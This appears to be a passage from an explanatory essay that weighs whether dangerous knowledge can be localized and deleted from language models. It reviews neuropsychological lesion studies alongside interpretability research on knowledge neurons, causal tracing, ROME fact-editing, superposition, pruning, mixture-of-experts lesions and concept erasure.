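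- Match the tests for difficulty before doing any damage, and make them as similar as possible apart from the knowledge they require. If only the virology test contains long Latin names, a part of the network that handles long names will look like a store of virology. When two lesions have opposite effects, check that each leaves the network better than the other does on one of the tests.
- Compare each targeted lesion with many random lesions of the same size. In 1930 Karl Lashley reported that rats forgot a complicated maze after losing more than 15% of the cortex, wherever the damage was, but remembered a simpler maze after losing as much as half. If a targeted lesion costs a model 30 points on virology and 5 on history, and random lesions of that size cost 25 and 4, then hardly any of the effect is due to the choice of target.
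- Use several kinds of damage, such as deleting units, cutting connections and adding noise. The choice doesn't always matter. When Guest and colleagues damaged a network that carried out the steps of making tea and coffee, four of the five methods they tried gave the same pattern of errors. In the hub network the choice changed the result, and they could only find this out by trying.
- Train the network several times from different random starting weights, vary the training data, and repeat each random lesion many times. Report the whole spread of results, including the lesions with no selective effect.
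- Test in both directions. If one lesion removes virology and spares chemistry, look for another that removes chemistry and spares virology. Without it, virology may simply be the more fragile subject.

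## Where a language model stores a fact

Premise 3 is that language models, like the brain in premise 2, keep different categories of knowledge in separate places. The simplest way to start testing this is with a single fact. If a model kept the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland in one identifiable spot, it might keep its facts about virology in a set of such spots, and a developer could delete them one by one. Between 2020 and 2022, three groups reported results suggesting that models store facts this way, but later work has undermined much of their case.

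### Feed-forward layers as memories

In the key-value picture of a feed-forward layer, each unit's value counts in proportion to a coefficient *m*, which depends on how well the unit's key *k* matches the input *x*:

*m* = *f*(*x* · *k*)

where *x* · *k* multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and *f* turns negative totals into zero. These layers contain about two-thirds of a transformer's weights, so they are an obvious place to look for facts.

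*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. The researchers picked 160 of its 65,536 keys at random and found the 25 pieces of training text that matched each key best. Graduate students then looked for patterns in these texts and found at least one for every key, and 3.6 on average. Keys in the lower layers mostly matched surface features, such as text ending in the word "substitutes", while those in the upper layers more often matched a topic, such as television shows.

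The researchers also converted each value into a ranking of possible next tokens. In the upper layers, the top-ranked token was the one that followed the key's best-matching text in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% by chance. Keys and values are therefore related, but the top-ranked token is rarely the one that comes next.

These findings are still far from showing one unit per fact. The example patterns are word endings, topics and types of phrase, and a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the units in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked next token was not the top-ranked token of any single unit in it.

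### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, made the stronger claim that particular units, or neurons, express particular facts. They used BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks, and tested it on 27,738 facts in several wordings each, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They scored each neuron by raising its activity from zero to its normal level and adding up the effect on the probability *P* of the right answer. For a single neuron, this comes to

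score = *P*(neuron at its normal level) − *P*(neuron at zero)

To exclude neurons that merely respond to certain words, the researchers kept only those that scored highly across most wordings of the same fact, which left about four neurons per fact. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31%. When the researchers chose neurons only for their high activity, setting them to zero reduced the probability by just 1.5%. Two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared 1.2 neurons on average, while facts of different types shared almost none.

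Dai and colleagues adjusted their threshold until the average number of neurons was between two and five, so the small number is not itself evidence that each fact is stored in only a few neurons. The 29% reduction is more informative. If a model gave "Dublin" a probability of 80%, a 29% reduction would leave it at 57%, still the most likely answer. Most of what produces the answer must therefore lie outside those four neurons.

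### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the steps in a model's computation that matter most for recalling a fact. Their main model was GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. Given the words "The Space Needle is in downtown", it predicts "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

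1. In the clean run, the model processes the words normally, and the researchers record its activity at every token and layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again but put back the clean activity at one token in one layer. The model then continues from there.

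The effect of that piece of activity is the probability it recovers:

effect = *P*(Seattle, restored) − *P*(Seattle, corrupted)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring activity in a single place recovered up to 8.7 points, with the largest recovery at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name (here, the end of "Needle"). Restoring only the output of the feed-forward layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more in the last layers, at the end of the prompt.

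Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve a subject's properties when they process the end of its name, and that attention later copies the relevant property to where the model produces its answer. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well. So even the best-known case for localization placed facts in a range of layers, without a specific location for each one.

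### Rewriting a single fact

To test this account, Meng and colleagues tried to overwrite facts, for example by making the model place the Space Needle in Paris. Their method, rank-one model editing or ROME, changes one matrix of weights, *W*, in one middle feed-forward layer. It treats the matrix as a memory that turns a key *k* into a value *Wk*. Here a key is the pattern of activity across all the layer's neurons, so the method does not assume that one neuron holds one fact. The edit has three steps:

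1. Find the key *k*\* for the subject. The researchers run the model on 50 short random texts that each end in "Space Needle" and average the activity at the last token.
2. Find a value *v*\* for the new fact. They search for an output of the layer that makes the model predict "Paris", with a penalty for changing what it predicts after "Space Needle is a". The penalty is there to stop the model from treating the Space Needle as a different kind of thing.
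3. Change the weights so that the key now produces the new value:

*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

The matrix *C* describes how keys usually vary, estimated from Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new weights by the key shows why the edit works:

*Ŵk*\* = *Wk*\* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\* = *Wk*\* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) = *v*\*

For any other key *k*, the output changes by Λ times the number (*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*. This number is small if *k* and *k*\* have little in common, so the edit should mostly not affect other subjects. "Rank-one" means the change to the matrix is a single column times a single row.

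In a test with thousands of false facts, the edited model rated the new answer as more likely than the true one in almost every case, and 96% of the time when the researchers reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it still rated the true answer as more likely 75% of the time, compared with 78% before the edit. Ordinary further training on the new fact reduced that figure to 40%. In one example, the researchers edited the model to change Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. The model then credited him with inventing the first vaccine, but it still placed another physicist, Robert Millikan, in the same field as before.

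### Editing facts where tracing does not find them

The success of these edits seemed to confirm that tracing had found where the model stored its facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this with 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with six billion weights, could complete correctly. They traced each fact and then tried editing it at different layers. If an edit works by replacing a stored fact, it should work best at the layers where tracing finds that fact.

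A larger tracing effect did not predict a more successful edit. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation between the two was slightly negative, at −0.13. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. Tracing also located many facts mainly in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that the usual methods edit successfully.

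ROME's average success was more than 96% at every layer except the last, which may have left too little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried 20 combinations of editing task and method, many with much more varied results, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added at most 0.3 points when the task was to erase a fact, which is closest to what a developer would want to do with dangerous knowledge.

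They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from other layers, because each layer adds its output to a running total. As they put it, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored in the edited layer. As with the transistors whose removal stopped Donkey Kong, changing one part can have a specific effect without revealing what that part is for.

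The experiments tested GPT-J and GPT-2 XL with short English prompts about simple facts. Hase and colleagues warn that results may differ for larger models and other kinds of knowledge.

### Grammar neurons and one-way edits

In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the knowledge-neuron method to look for grammar instead of facts. In BERT, they found one neuron linked to "this" and "that" and another linked to "these" and "those". The method located grammar about as narrowly as it had located facts, and in the same upper layers.

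Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words such as "these" and "several" less likely. It did the same to "scattered", which is not plural but often comes before plural nouns. The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words often occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Editing such neurons also had a weak effect, reversing the model's choice between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word in at most 5.2% of cases. In tests on facts cited by Niu and colleagues, editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer between 1.7% and 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and the test.

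ROME reliably changed the answer to the targeted prompt, but often left the answers to closely related prompts unchanged. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache and a dentist for tooth pain. Meng and colleagues had acknowledged that their edits work in only one direction, so changing the answer to the reversed sentence requires a second edit.

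Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. That conclusion depends partly on how strictly one defines knowledge, since a person can also know a fact and fail to recall it from an unfamiliar cue. But under any definition, if an edit changes what a model writes about toothache and not about tooth pain, a similar edit meant to remove a dangerous fact could suppress it under one name and leave it available under another.

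### More features than neurons

Even if researchers knew which neurons took part in recalling a fact, deleting them could damage other knowledge, because the same neuron can help represent many features. A feature is anything a layer encodes, such as a topic. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition, by giving each feature its own direction, or pattern across neurons, instead of its own neuron.

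Suppose a layer has only two neurons but has to represent three topics. It can space their patterns evenly around a circle:

viruses = (1, 0), parrots = (−0.5, 0.87), pasta = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer identifies a topic by multiplying the two neurons' activity by that topic's pattern, adding the results and treating negative totals as zero. For a text about parrots, the total is 1 for parrots and −0.5 for each other topic, so only parrots register. Two topics in the same text would weaken each other's signals, so this arrangement suits topics that rarely occur together. The table shows the strength of each topic's signal after an attempted removal.

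| Change to the layer | Viruses | Parrots | Pasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set neuron 1 to zero | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Set neuron 2 to zero | 1 | 0.25, tied with pasta | 0.25, tied with parrots |
| Subtract the parrot direction | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

Someone who wanted to remove parrots would probably choose neuron 2, which responds to them more strongly than neuron 1. Setting it to zero would leave a weak parrot signal and make parrots indistinguishable from pasta. Subtracting the parrot direction removes parrots completely, but the other topics each lose a quarter of their signal, because three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles to each other. A real layer has thousands of neurons, so most pairs of directions can be nearly at right angles and each removal can do less harm, but the damage can add up if a developer removes many features.

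Superposition would explain why the graduate students found several patterns for a typical key, but individual neurons can still be interpretable. Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, an extra network that breaks a layer's activity down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares these directions with the feed-forward layer's own neurons and finds the neurons nearly as easy to interpret.

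### Several paths to Angela Merkel's mother tongue

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg's *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) offers some of the most direct evidence that models spread single facts across layers. They studied two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), each with about eight billion weights. For each model, they chose 2,000 facts that it could complete correctly with a single token. Their main example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German".

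They first had to find the layer at which the model finishes processing the name. They copied the activity at "Angela Merkel" after a given layer into every later layer, so that no later layer could add anything to it. They call this locking. When they locked the name too early, the model produced a useless word such as "The". In the example, locking at layer 9 still gave "German", so the later layers did not need to process the name further. On average, Llama finished processing names at about layer 5 and Qwen at about layer 8.

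The next step, isolation, shows which of the earlier layers the model needs. The researchers ran the same sentence with Bill Gates's name, for which the answer is "English". They passed Merkel's name through only a few chosen layers and used activity from the Gates run for the others. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the activity from Merkel's name in those other layers.

They searched for the longest possible jumps. Jumping straight to layer 5 produced "English", so that jump was too long. Jumping to layer 4 worked, and so did a second jump from there to layer 8. The search ends with a minimal path, a set of layers that are all necessary for the answer.

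Hochman and colleagues looked for a second path by repeating the search and continuing it past the point where the model normally finishes with the name.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of the first path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| First paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of the second path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
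| Average layer where the second path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

The lengths count the name's starting representation as one step. For a typical fact, several layers have to process the name before the answer is available. The "non-contiguous" in the title describes Qwen better than Llama, because two-thirds of Llama's first paths used every layer up to their end. The second paths were longer, ended much deeper in the model and skipped many more layers. For about a third of the facts in each model, the researchers could join the start of the first path to the end of the second and still get the right answer.

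The last layer of a path does not always contain everything the model needs. Keeping only the activity from the end of the first path, and replacing everything before it with activity from the Gates run, made Llama fail on 44.5% of the facts and Qwen on 56%. In these cases, the model's processing of later words in the sentence also used information from the name at earlier layers.

Activity from the Gates run might have distorted the paths, so the researchers repeated the search, this time filling the gaps with Merkel's own activity from the path. The paths' lengths hardly changed, but Llama's second paths ended at layer 17.7 on average instead of 13.9. The number of steps seems to be a fairly stable property of how the model recalls a fact, while their location depends partly on the method.

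These results could explain why tracing is a poor guide to where to edit. If recall takes several steps, an edit can succeed by interfering with any necessary step, wherever the rest of the information is.

### Backup routes

Hochman and colleagues say they do not know whether the models use the second paths in normal operation. The paths might be "degenerate remnants of the training process" that work only when a researcher forces activity through them. But there may also be more paths than the researchers found, because they tried only a small share of the possible combinations of layers.

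Even a path that a model never normally uses would matter for removal if it took over when the first one failed. Hochman and colleagues cite two studies that found this kind of compensation in other tasks. McGrath and colleagues (2023) described the "hydra effect", in which ablating one component makes others compensate for it. Wang and colleagues (2022) found backup attention heads that take over from the main heads only when those are disrupted. Nobody has yet shown that the second paths for facts take over by themselves.

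Neurons may also be redundant. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) reports that distinct sets of neurons can store the same fact. It calls them "degenerate knowledge neurons", after the biological term for different structures that can do the same job. To keep the search manageable, the researchers looked only at pairs of neurons, so they could not have found larger groups.

Reasoning in writing before it answers gives a model another way to reach a fact. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked three models questions with written reasoning switched on or off. Most of the questions were simple and needed no working out. With reasoning on, the models found correct answers that they had practically no chance of giving with it off, even in 100 attempts. Most of the gain came from related facts that the models wrote down as they reasoned. But when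 the researchers replaced the reasoning of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with "Let me think" repeated many times, its accuracy on one set of questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. A developer who tested for a removed fact only with reasoning off could therefore wrongly conclude that it was gone.

### A stage of processing, not an address

Researchers have had more success locating the stage at which models look up facts. Meng and colleagues found it in the middle feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL, at the end of the subject's name, and Hochman and colleagues found that newer models usually finish processing the name in their early to middle layers. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) aimed to remove facts, and they used a different method to find a similar stage. They trained simple classifiers to read an athlete's sport from a model's internal activity, and took the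 lookup layers to be those where the classifiers' accuracy rose sharply. Other components extract the answer later, and Guo and colleagues suspect that methods that measure only effects on the output tend to identify those components instead.

A developer could not just remove the lookup layers, because the model uses many of the same layers for facts about athletes, capitals and Angela Merkel. No one has found a comparable place for each fact. Hochman and colleagues switched whole layers in and out, so a fact might still depend on just a few directions within each layer of a path. To erase the fact, a developer would have to find those directions in every path that leads to the answer and remove them without harming the features that share their neurons.

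This rules out the simplest version of premise 3, in which a model stores each fact about virology separately. But the premise is about categories, and a model could spread every fact about viruses over many layers and still use different neurons or directions for viruses than for cooking.

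## Whether language models keep subject areas in separate parts

A language model has no separate place for each fact, but it might still use one set of neurons or directions for viruses and another for cooking. Some researchers look for this kind of organization by mapping a model's concepts and checking whether related ones lie close together. Others remove or damage parts of the model and test which abilities suffer. The two methods can give different results, because how close two concepts lie doesn't determine whether they depend on the same weights.

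Suppose a layer has two units, and each unit's weights add a pattern to the layer's output. Viruses activate only unit 1, which adds (1, 0.2), and bacteria activate only unit 2, which adds (1, −0.2). Researchers usually measure closeness by the cosine of the angle between two patterns, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Here it is

(1 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.2)) / (√1.04 × √1.04) = 0.92

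Viruses and bacteria are close together, but deleting unit 1 removes viruses and leaves bacteria intact.

In the toy network with distributed knowledge, by contrast, the patterns for parrots, (1, 1), and hammers, (1, −1), are at right angles, so a map would show two unrelated topics, even though silencing either unit weakens both. A developer who wants to delete the weights for virology therefore can't rely on a map alone, because topics that look unrelated on it may depend on the same units.

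### Maps of a model's concepts

Many of these maps come from sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activity *x* from a long list of directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, each with a strength *f* that cannot be negative:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Training minimizes the error in this reconstruction plus a penalty on the total strength:

‖*x* − (*f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …)‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

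Because of the penalty, most strengths are zero for any given text, and each direction tends to respond to one recognizable concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) cite two studies in which features with similar functions also pointed in somewhat similar directions. These are *The Geometry of Concepts*, by Li and colleagues, and the study of Claude 3 Sonnet that found the Golden Gate Bridge feature. But they cite evidence that each feature is usually spread across many neurons, so a cluster of related features doesn't necessarily correspond to a cluster of neurons.

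Researchers can also group features by whether they are active at the same time. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) describes such groups for facts like China's capital, currency and language, and tests them by ablation. When the researchers ablated the group for a word's first letter, the model still ranked single letters highly, but many of them were other letters from the word, such as K, E and A for "break". The model may hold information about letters in a more general form, which the first-letter group activates. Similarly, ablating a group of features for one virus might leave more general knowledge of viruses in place. This kind of ablation also changes only the model's activity while it runs, not its weights.

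*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* compares how models represent two types of aphasia: Broca's, in which speech is halting and ungrammatical, and Wernicke's, in which it is fluent but makes little sense. The researchers gave models transcripts of speech from healthy people and from people with each type. For each type, they subtracted the models' average activity on healthy speech from the average on the patients' speech, which gave a direction. The two directions were close, with a typical cosine between 0.79 and 0.90. After the researchers removed what all types of aphasia had in common, what remained of the two directions pointed away from each other.

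Adding one of these directions to a model's activity produced the intended type of aphasia in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts. In the same models, removing certain sets of attention heads produced the intended type on one prompt, but removing the same sets produced it in only 1 of 139 answers to other prompts. The directions captured the difference between the two types much better than the heads did. However, making a model imitate a patient is different from removing its knowledge.

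### Pruning a model down to one skill

Pruning means deleting parts of a network that a chosen task doesn't need. If a model's skills used separate neurons, researchers could keep the neurons for one skill and delete the rest.

Michaud and colleagues first tried this with small networks and an artificial task. Each input was a string of 0s and 1s that began with six switches. Each switch had its own three positions later in the string, and the network had to compute whether the positions for the active switches contained an odd number of 1s. The training data had two families of problems. One used switches 1 to 3, one at a time or all together, and the other used switches 4 to 6 in the same way. The two families shared no positions, so the network could have solved them with separate neurons.

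The researchers tried to keep only the combined problem for switches 1 to 3. They gave each neuron a score based on that problem,

score = |average loss with the neuron − average loss without it|

and deleted the lowest-scoring neurons first. Accuracy soon fell, but 1,000 steps of further training on the same problem could restore it, which allowed them to delete more neurons. Even when they had deleted as many as they could, a little training often brought back some of the ability to solve the combined problem for switches 4 to 6. How much came back depended on the network's random starting weights, and in some networks the unwanted skill was gone.

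So gradient descent often mixes two unrelated skills. Michaud and colleagues separated them afterwards by training the network further on the wanted problem, with a penalty that pushed each neuron's weights towards zero together. They could then prune more heavily, and the unwanted skill did not return at any level of pruning.

Skills can also build on one another. In a version with four switches, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined problem when the training data also included the single-switch problems. Without the single-switch problems, none of 40 networks learned it within two billion examples. Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived. But advanced virology may build on basic biology in a similar way, and if so, a model might use some of the same neurons for both.

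The researchers also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, to keep its ability to predict Python code. They deleted the neurons that seemed least important for Python and, as a control, deleted neurons at random. After a moderate amount of further training on Python, the randomly pruned models did about as well as the others. If the model had kept Python in its own set of neurons, random pruning would have destroyed many of them, and the randomly pruned models should have done worse.

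This is evidence against a separate store for Python, but it isn't decisive. Further training may have rebuilt the ability from whatever neurons remained. The scores were also estimates that correlated only moderately with the true effect of deleting a neuron, and Michaud and colleagues say that a more sophisticated method might work better. They tested the pruned models only on Python, so no one knows how much knowledge of history or cooking those models lost.

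### Neurons for different kinds of reasoning

Larger models show much clearer divisions between broad kinds of task. Han, Andreas and colleagues studied six models with 24 to 123 billion weights in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026). They used 46 tasks of four kinds: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), reasoning about the physical world, and reasoning about people. In humans, these four depend on different brain networks.

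Each task consisted of pairs of problems that differed in one detail, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The researchers scored every neuron in the feed-forward layers:

score = (activity for 86 + 15 − activity for 86 + 16) × gradient

Here the gradient measures how much a small change in the neuron's activity would change the model's preference for one answer over the other. The sets of top 0.1% neurons for each task overlapped by an average of 12.9% for two tasks of the same kind and 3.0% for two tasks of different kinds. Random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.1% at most, so even different kinds of task share far more of these neurons than chance would predict.

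Han and colleagues tested whether the neurons mattered by replacing the neurons' activity with what it would have been for the other problem in the pair. They replaced the activity of the top neurons for one task while the model worked on another task.

| Kind of task whose neurons they disrupted | Loss of accuracy on other tasks of that kind | Loss of accuracy on other kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
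| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Average accuracy before the damage was between 81% and 85% for all four kinds of task, and every lesion included the same share of neurons, so the neurons for one kind of task serve as a control for the others. The selective deficits also go in both directions, and setting the neurons to zero gave similar results.

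Shared vocabulary could have produced some of this pattern, because the social tasks mention feelings and the physical ones mention materials. To check, the researchers looked at GPT-2, an older model that represents the meanings of such words but cannot do the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning.

This is good evidence that large models partly separate kinds of thinking. It is much weaker evidence about whether they separate subjects, because questions about viruses and pasta can both require grammar, arithmetic and physical reasoning. None of the 46 tasks compares knowledge of one subject with knowledge of another the way J.B.R.'s tests did.

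Han and colleagues' explanation for the separation of abilities also applies only partly to subjects. They point out that following a detective story can require logic, physics and an understanding of motives at once, and that these would interfere with one another if they used the same neurons. Virology and cooking seldom appear in the same passage, so there is less reason to keep them apart. But they also suggest that separate neurons prevent training on one ability from disturbing another, and this could be a reason to separate subjects too.

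### Experts that specialize without instructions

Mixture-of-experts models seem more likely to separate subjects. Their feed-forward layers consist of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Designers usually don't assign subjects to the experts, so any specialization develops during training.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, compared OLMoE with OLMo, a similar model without experts. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts and uses eight per layer for each token. The researchers trained copies of both models on the speech of patients with Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia, and ranked the experts in OLMoE and the neurons in OLMo by how much each contributed to that training. They then overwrote the weights of up to 2% of the experts or neurons with random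 numbers, starting with the highest-ranked.

On a clinical language test, these lesions did more harm than random lesions of the same size in both models. In OLMo, the Broca and Wernicke lesions ended up lowering the total score by similar amounts. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesion lowered it faster, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the experts are more separable. But the total score measures how severe an impairment is, not what kind, so the Wernicke experts may just matter more for language in general. Their analysis of grammar is more convincing. In OLMoE, the experts linked to each type of aphasia mattered most for particular grammatical constructions, while the equivalent neurons in OLMo mattered for a wide range.

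An earlier study of OLMoE, *Bridging Brains and Models* (2025), found that the model's ability to compare the meanings of sentences depended heavily on a small share of its experts. Disabling the most important 10% cut its score from 0.57 to 0.11. But some experts mattered for both meaning and grammar, and when the researchers disabled experts one at a time, disabling one particular expert did the most damage to both.

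These lesion experiments tested language functions, so they don't show whether a router sends most text about virology to a few experts or sorts tokens by something more superficial, such as whether they are verbs or punctuation marks. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the apparent separation may partly reflect how the router works. When developers add experts for a chosen subject, as Roland and colleagues did, they know in advance what each expert is supposed to hold.

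### Lesions that imitate aphasia

Most other lesion studies of language models also test language. Their results are evidence for separate parts only if random damage would not have had the same effect. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*. When they ablated the 1% of units that mattered most for a grammatical rule, accuracy on that rule fell by 7.61% on average. Ablating a random 1% lowered it by 1.68%, so more than a fifth of the effect did not depend on choosing the right units. Average losses from targeted damage ranged from 0.76% to 20.91% across the seven models.

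In each lesion, Roll and colleagues zeroed a random quarter, half or three-quarters of the weights in one component of one layer, or all of them. They compared attention with feed-forward layers only within the same model, at the same depth and severity and with the same prompts, so unequal tests do not explain the differences they found. Feed-forward damage produced more vagueness, repetition and off-topic text, while attention damage did relatively more harm to fluency and word forms.

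The differences were small, however. At least one symptom appeared in 59.4% of answers after feed-forward damage and 56.8% after attention damage. The symptom that stood out most after feed-forward damage was unclear meaning, but it was only 2.2 percentage points more common than the average for all lesions. The contrast was much larger in the model with seven billion weights, in which the researchers damaged several layers at once. Zeroing a quarter of the weights in one feed-forward component caused repetition loops in 41% of answers, compared with 2% for one attention component. Some difference is expected because attention and feed-forward layers are designed to do different jobs. This difference does not show how either type of layer organizes subjects.

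*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* also reports an experiment with random damage. The experiment used only the 158 pictures that the intact model named correctly. Each trial multiplied the weights of randomly chosen units in one layer by random factors. The experiment covered 4,000 combinations of layer, number of units and amount of noise, with 50 trials of each. On average, the model still named 72% of the pictures after damage to its last layer, but only 20% after damage to its first.

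The choice of units within a layer mattered much less. When the researchers damaged only the units most involved in naming, the model's errors matched those of patients about as well as before. The close matches with individual patients also depend heavily on how many combinations the researchers tried. Five randomly chosen combinations matched 35% of patients on at least six of the seven types of response. Artificial data with the same mix of responses, but without the links between them, matched 26%.

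*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) also reports that language-model errors resemble those of patients across a broad band of layers rather than in a single place. It compares errors across 40 layers, with 50 random repetitions. The errors most resembled those of patients at layer 15 when the wrong word was unrelated to the right one, at layer 21 when the two were similar in both sound and meaning, and at layer 35 when they were related only in meaning.

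Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, linked a damaged language model's errors to places in the human brain. They trained a statistical model on data from stroke patients to predict the site of the damage from a patient's errors, then gave it the language model's errors. In 67% of the picture-naming conditions, the match between the predicted site and the actual damage in patients with similar errors was better than chance. But the statistical model had learned which errors go with which sites in patients, so it would make the same prediction for those errors whatever had caused them. Fridriksson and colleagues do not claim that the brain and the language model work the same way.

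*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* used a guided search, rather than random lesions, to choose which of a model's attention heads to remove. The search ranked the heads by how much removing each one made the model's speech resemble a chosen type of aphasia. It then removed them in that order until a classifier recognized the type, and restored any that were unnecessary. Comparisons with eight other ways of choosing what to remove show that the search is effective, but not how often removing random sets of heads would produce the same symptoms.

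The researchers checked whether the damage spread to knowledge, using questions on general facts about the world and on high-school world history. The median drop in the log-probability of the right answer was 0.89, so a typical lesion left the right answer with about 41% of its former probability (e^−0.89 ≈ 0.41). Yet the search had chosen the heads only for their effect on how the model told the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a sandwich. The drop ranged from 0.11 in one family of models to 1.59 in another.

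### Animals and tools in a language model

No one appears to have published the closest equivalent of J.B.R.'s case, an experiment in which researchers damage a language model and compare its remaining knowledge of living and nonliving things. The picture-naming study came close, because its pictures included peas, a pear, a tractor and a pen, but the researchers sorted the answers by type of error, not by category. Rogers, Guest and others have compared animals with artifacts in damaged networks, but only in small ones built for the purpose.

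A more recent simulation suggests that the results would depend on when the model is tested. In *Revisiting the Role of Relearning in Semantic Dementia* (2025), researchers deleted neurons from a small network that had learned both general and specific features of things. Without further training, the network lost both at the same time. When it could relearn after the damage, it lost the specific features first, as patients with semantic dementia do. Researchers who lesion a language model should therefore compare categories both immediately after the damage and after further training.

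Premise 3 currently has good support for broad kinds of reasoning, but not for subject areas. The Python experiment comes closest to a direct test for subject areas, and its result counts against the premise.

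## Whether dangerous knowledge forms a category

Premise 4 is that dangerous knowledge is a category of the same kind as animals or tools. Finding that virology is stored separately from cooking in a model would not prove this premise, because developers want to remove only the part of virology that would help someone make a weapon. The facts in that part may have little in common except their use.

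### Things to save from a fire

In *Ad hoc categories*, Barsalou (1983) compared common categories, such as birds, with categories that people make up to achieve a goal. Common categories reflect properties that occur together. An animal with feathers probably flies and builds nests, and it is unlikely to have gills. But the members of a made-up category such as "things to take from one's home during a fire", which include children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket, share few properties. The dog has much more in common with mammals outside the house than with the stereo or the blanket.

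None of the three explanations of patients' deficits predicts that brain damage could remove knowledge of exactly the things worth saving from a fire. Knowledge of these things does not depend on one kind of information, evolution did not give it its own circuit, and the things have no cluster of shared features. A dog and a stereo are both worth saving, but damage that destroyed knowledge of animals would remove knowledge of dogs and every other mammal while sparing knowledge of stereos.

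Dangerous knowledge seems to span subjects that are connected only by a plan that uses them. Someone planning a chemical attack, for example, would need to know about the physical properties of compounds, where to buy materials and how transport security works.

There is also a case for treating dangerous knowledge as an ordinary category. Language models learn from text, and text about biological weapons has a specialist vocabulary. Barsalou suggested that a goal-based category may become well established in memory if people use it often, and biosecurity specialists use theirs every day. In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2025) used language models to recognize text about biosecurity and cybersecurity, then made the same models less likely to produce it. The altered models scored close to chance on tests of the erased subjects and kept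 their scores on unrelated tests.

Being able to recognize a category is weak evidence that its members share features. Barsalou found that people see some members of goal-based categories, such as things to save from a fire, as better examples than others, just as they do with furniture. They can agree on what to save even though the things are very different from each other. A model might likewise recognize dangerous text and still use the same weights for it as for ordinary biology.

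### How researchers define hazardous knowledge

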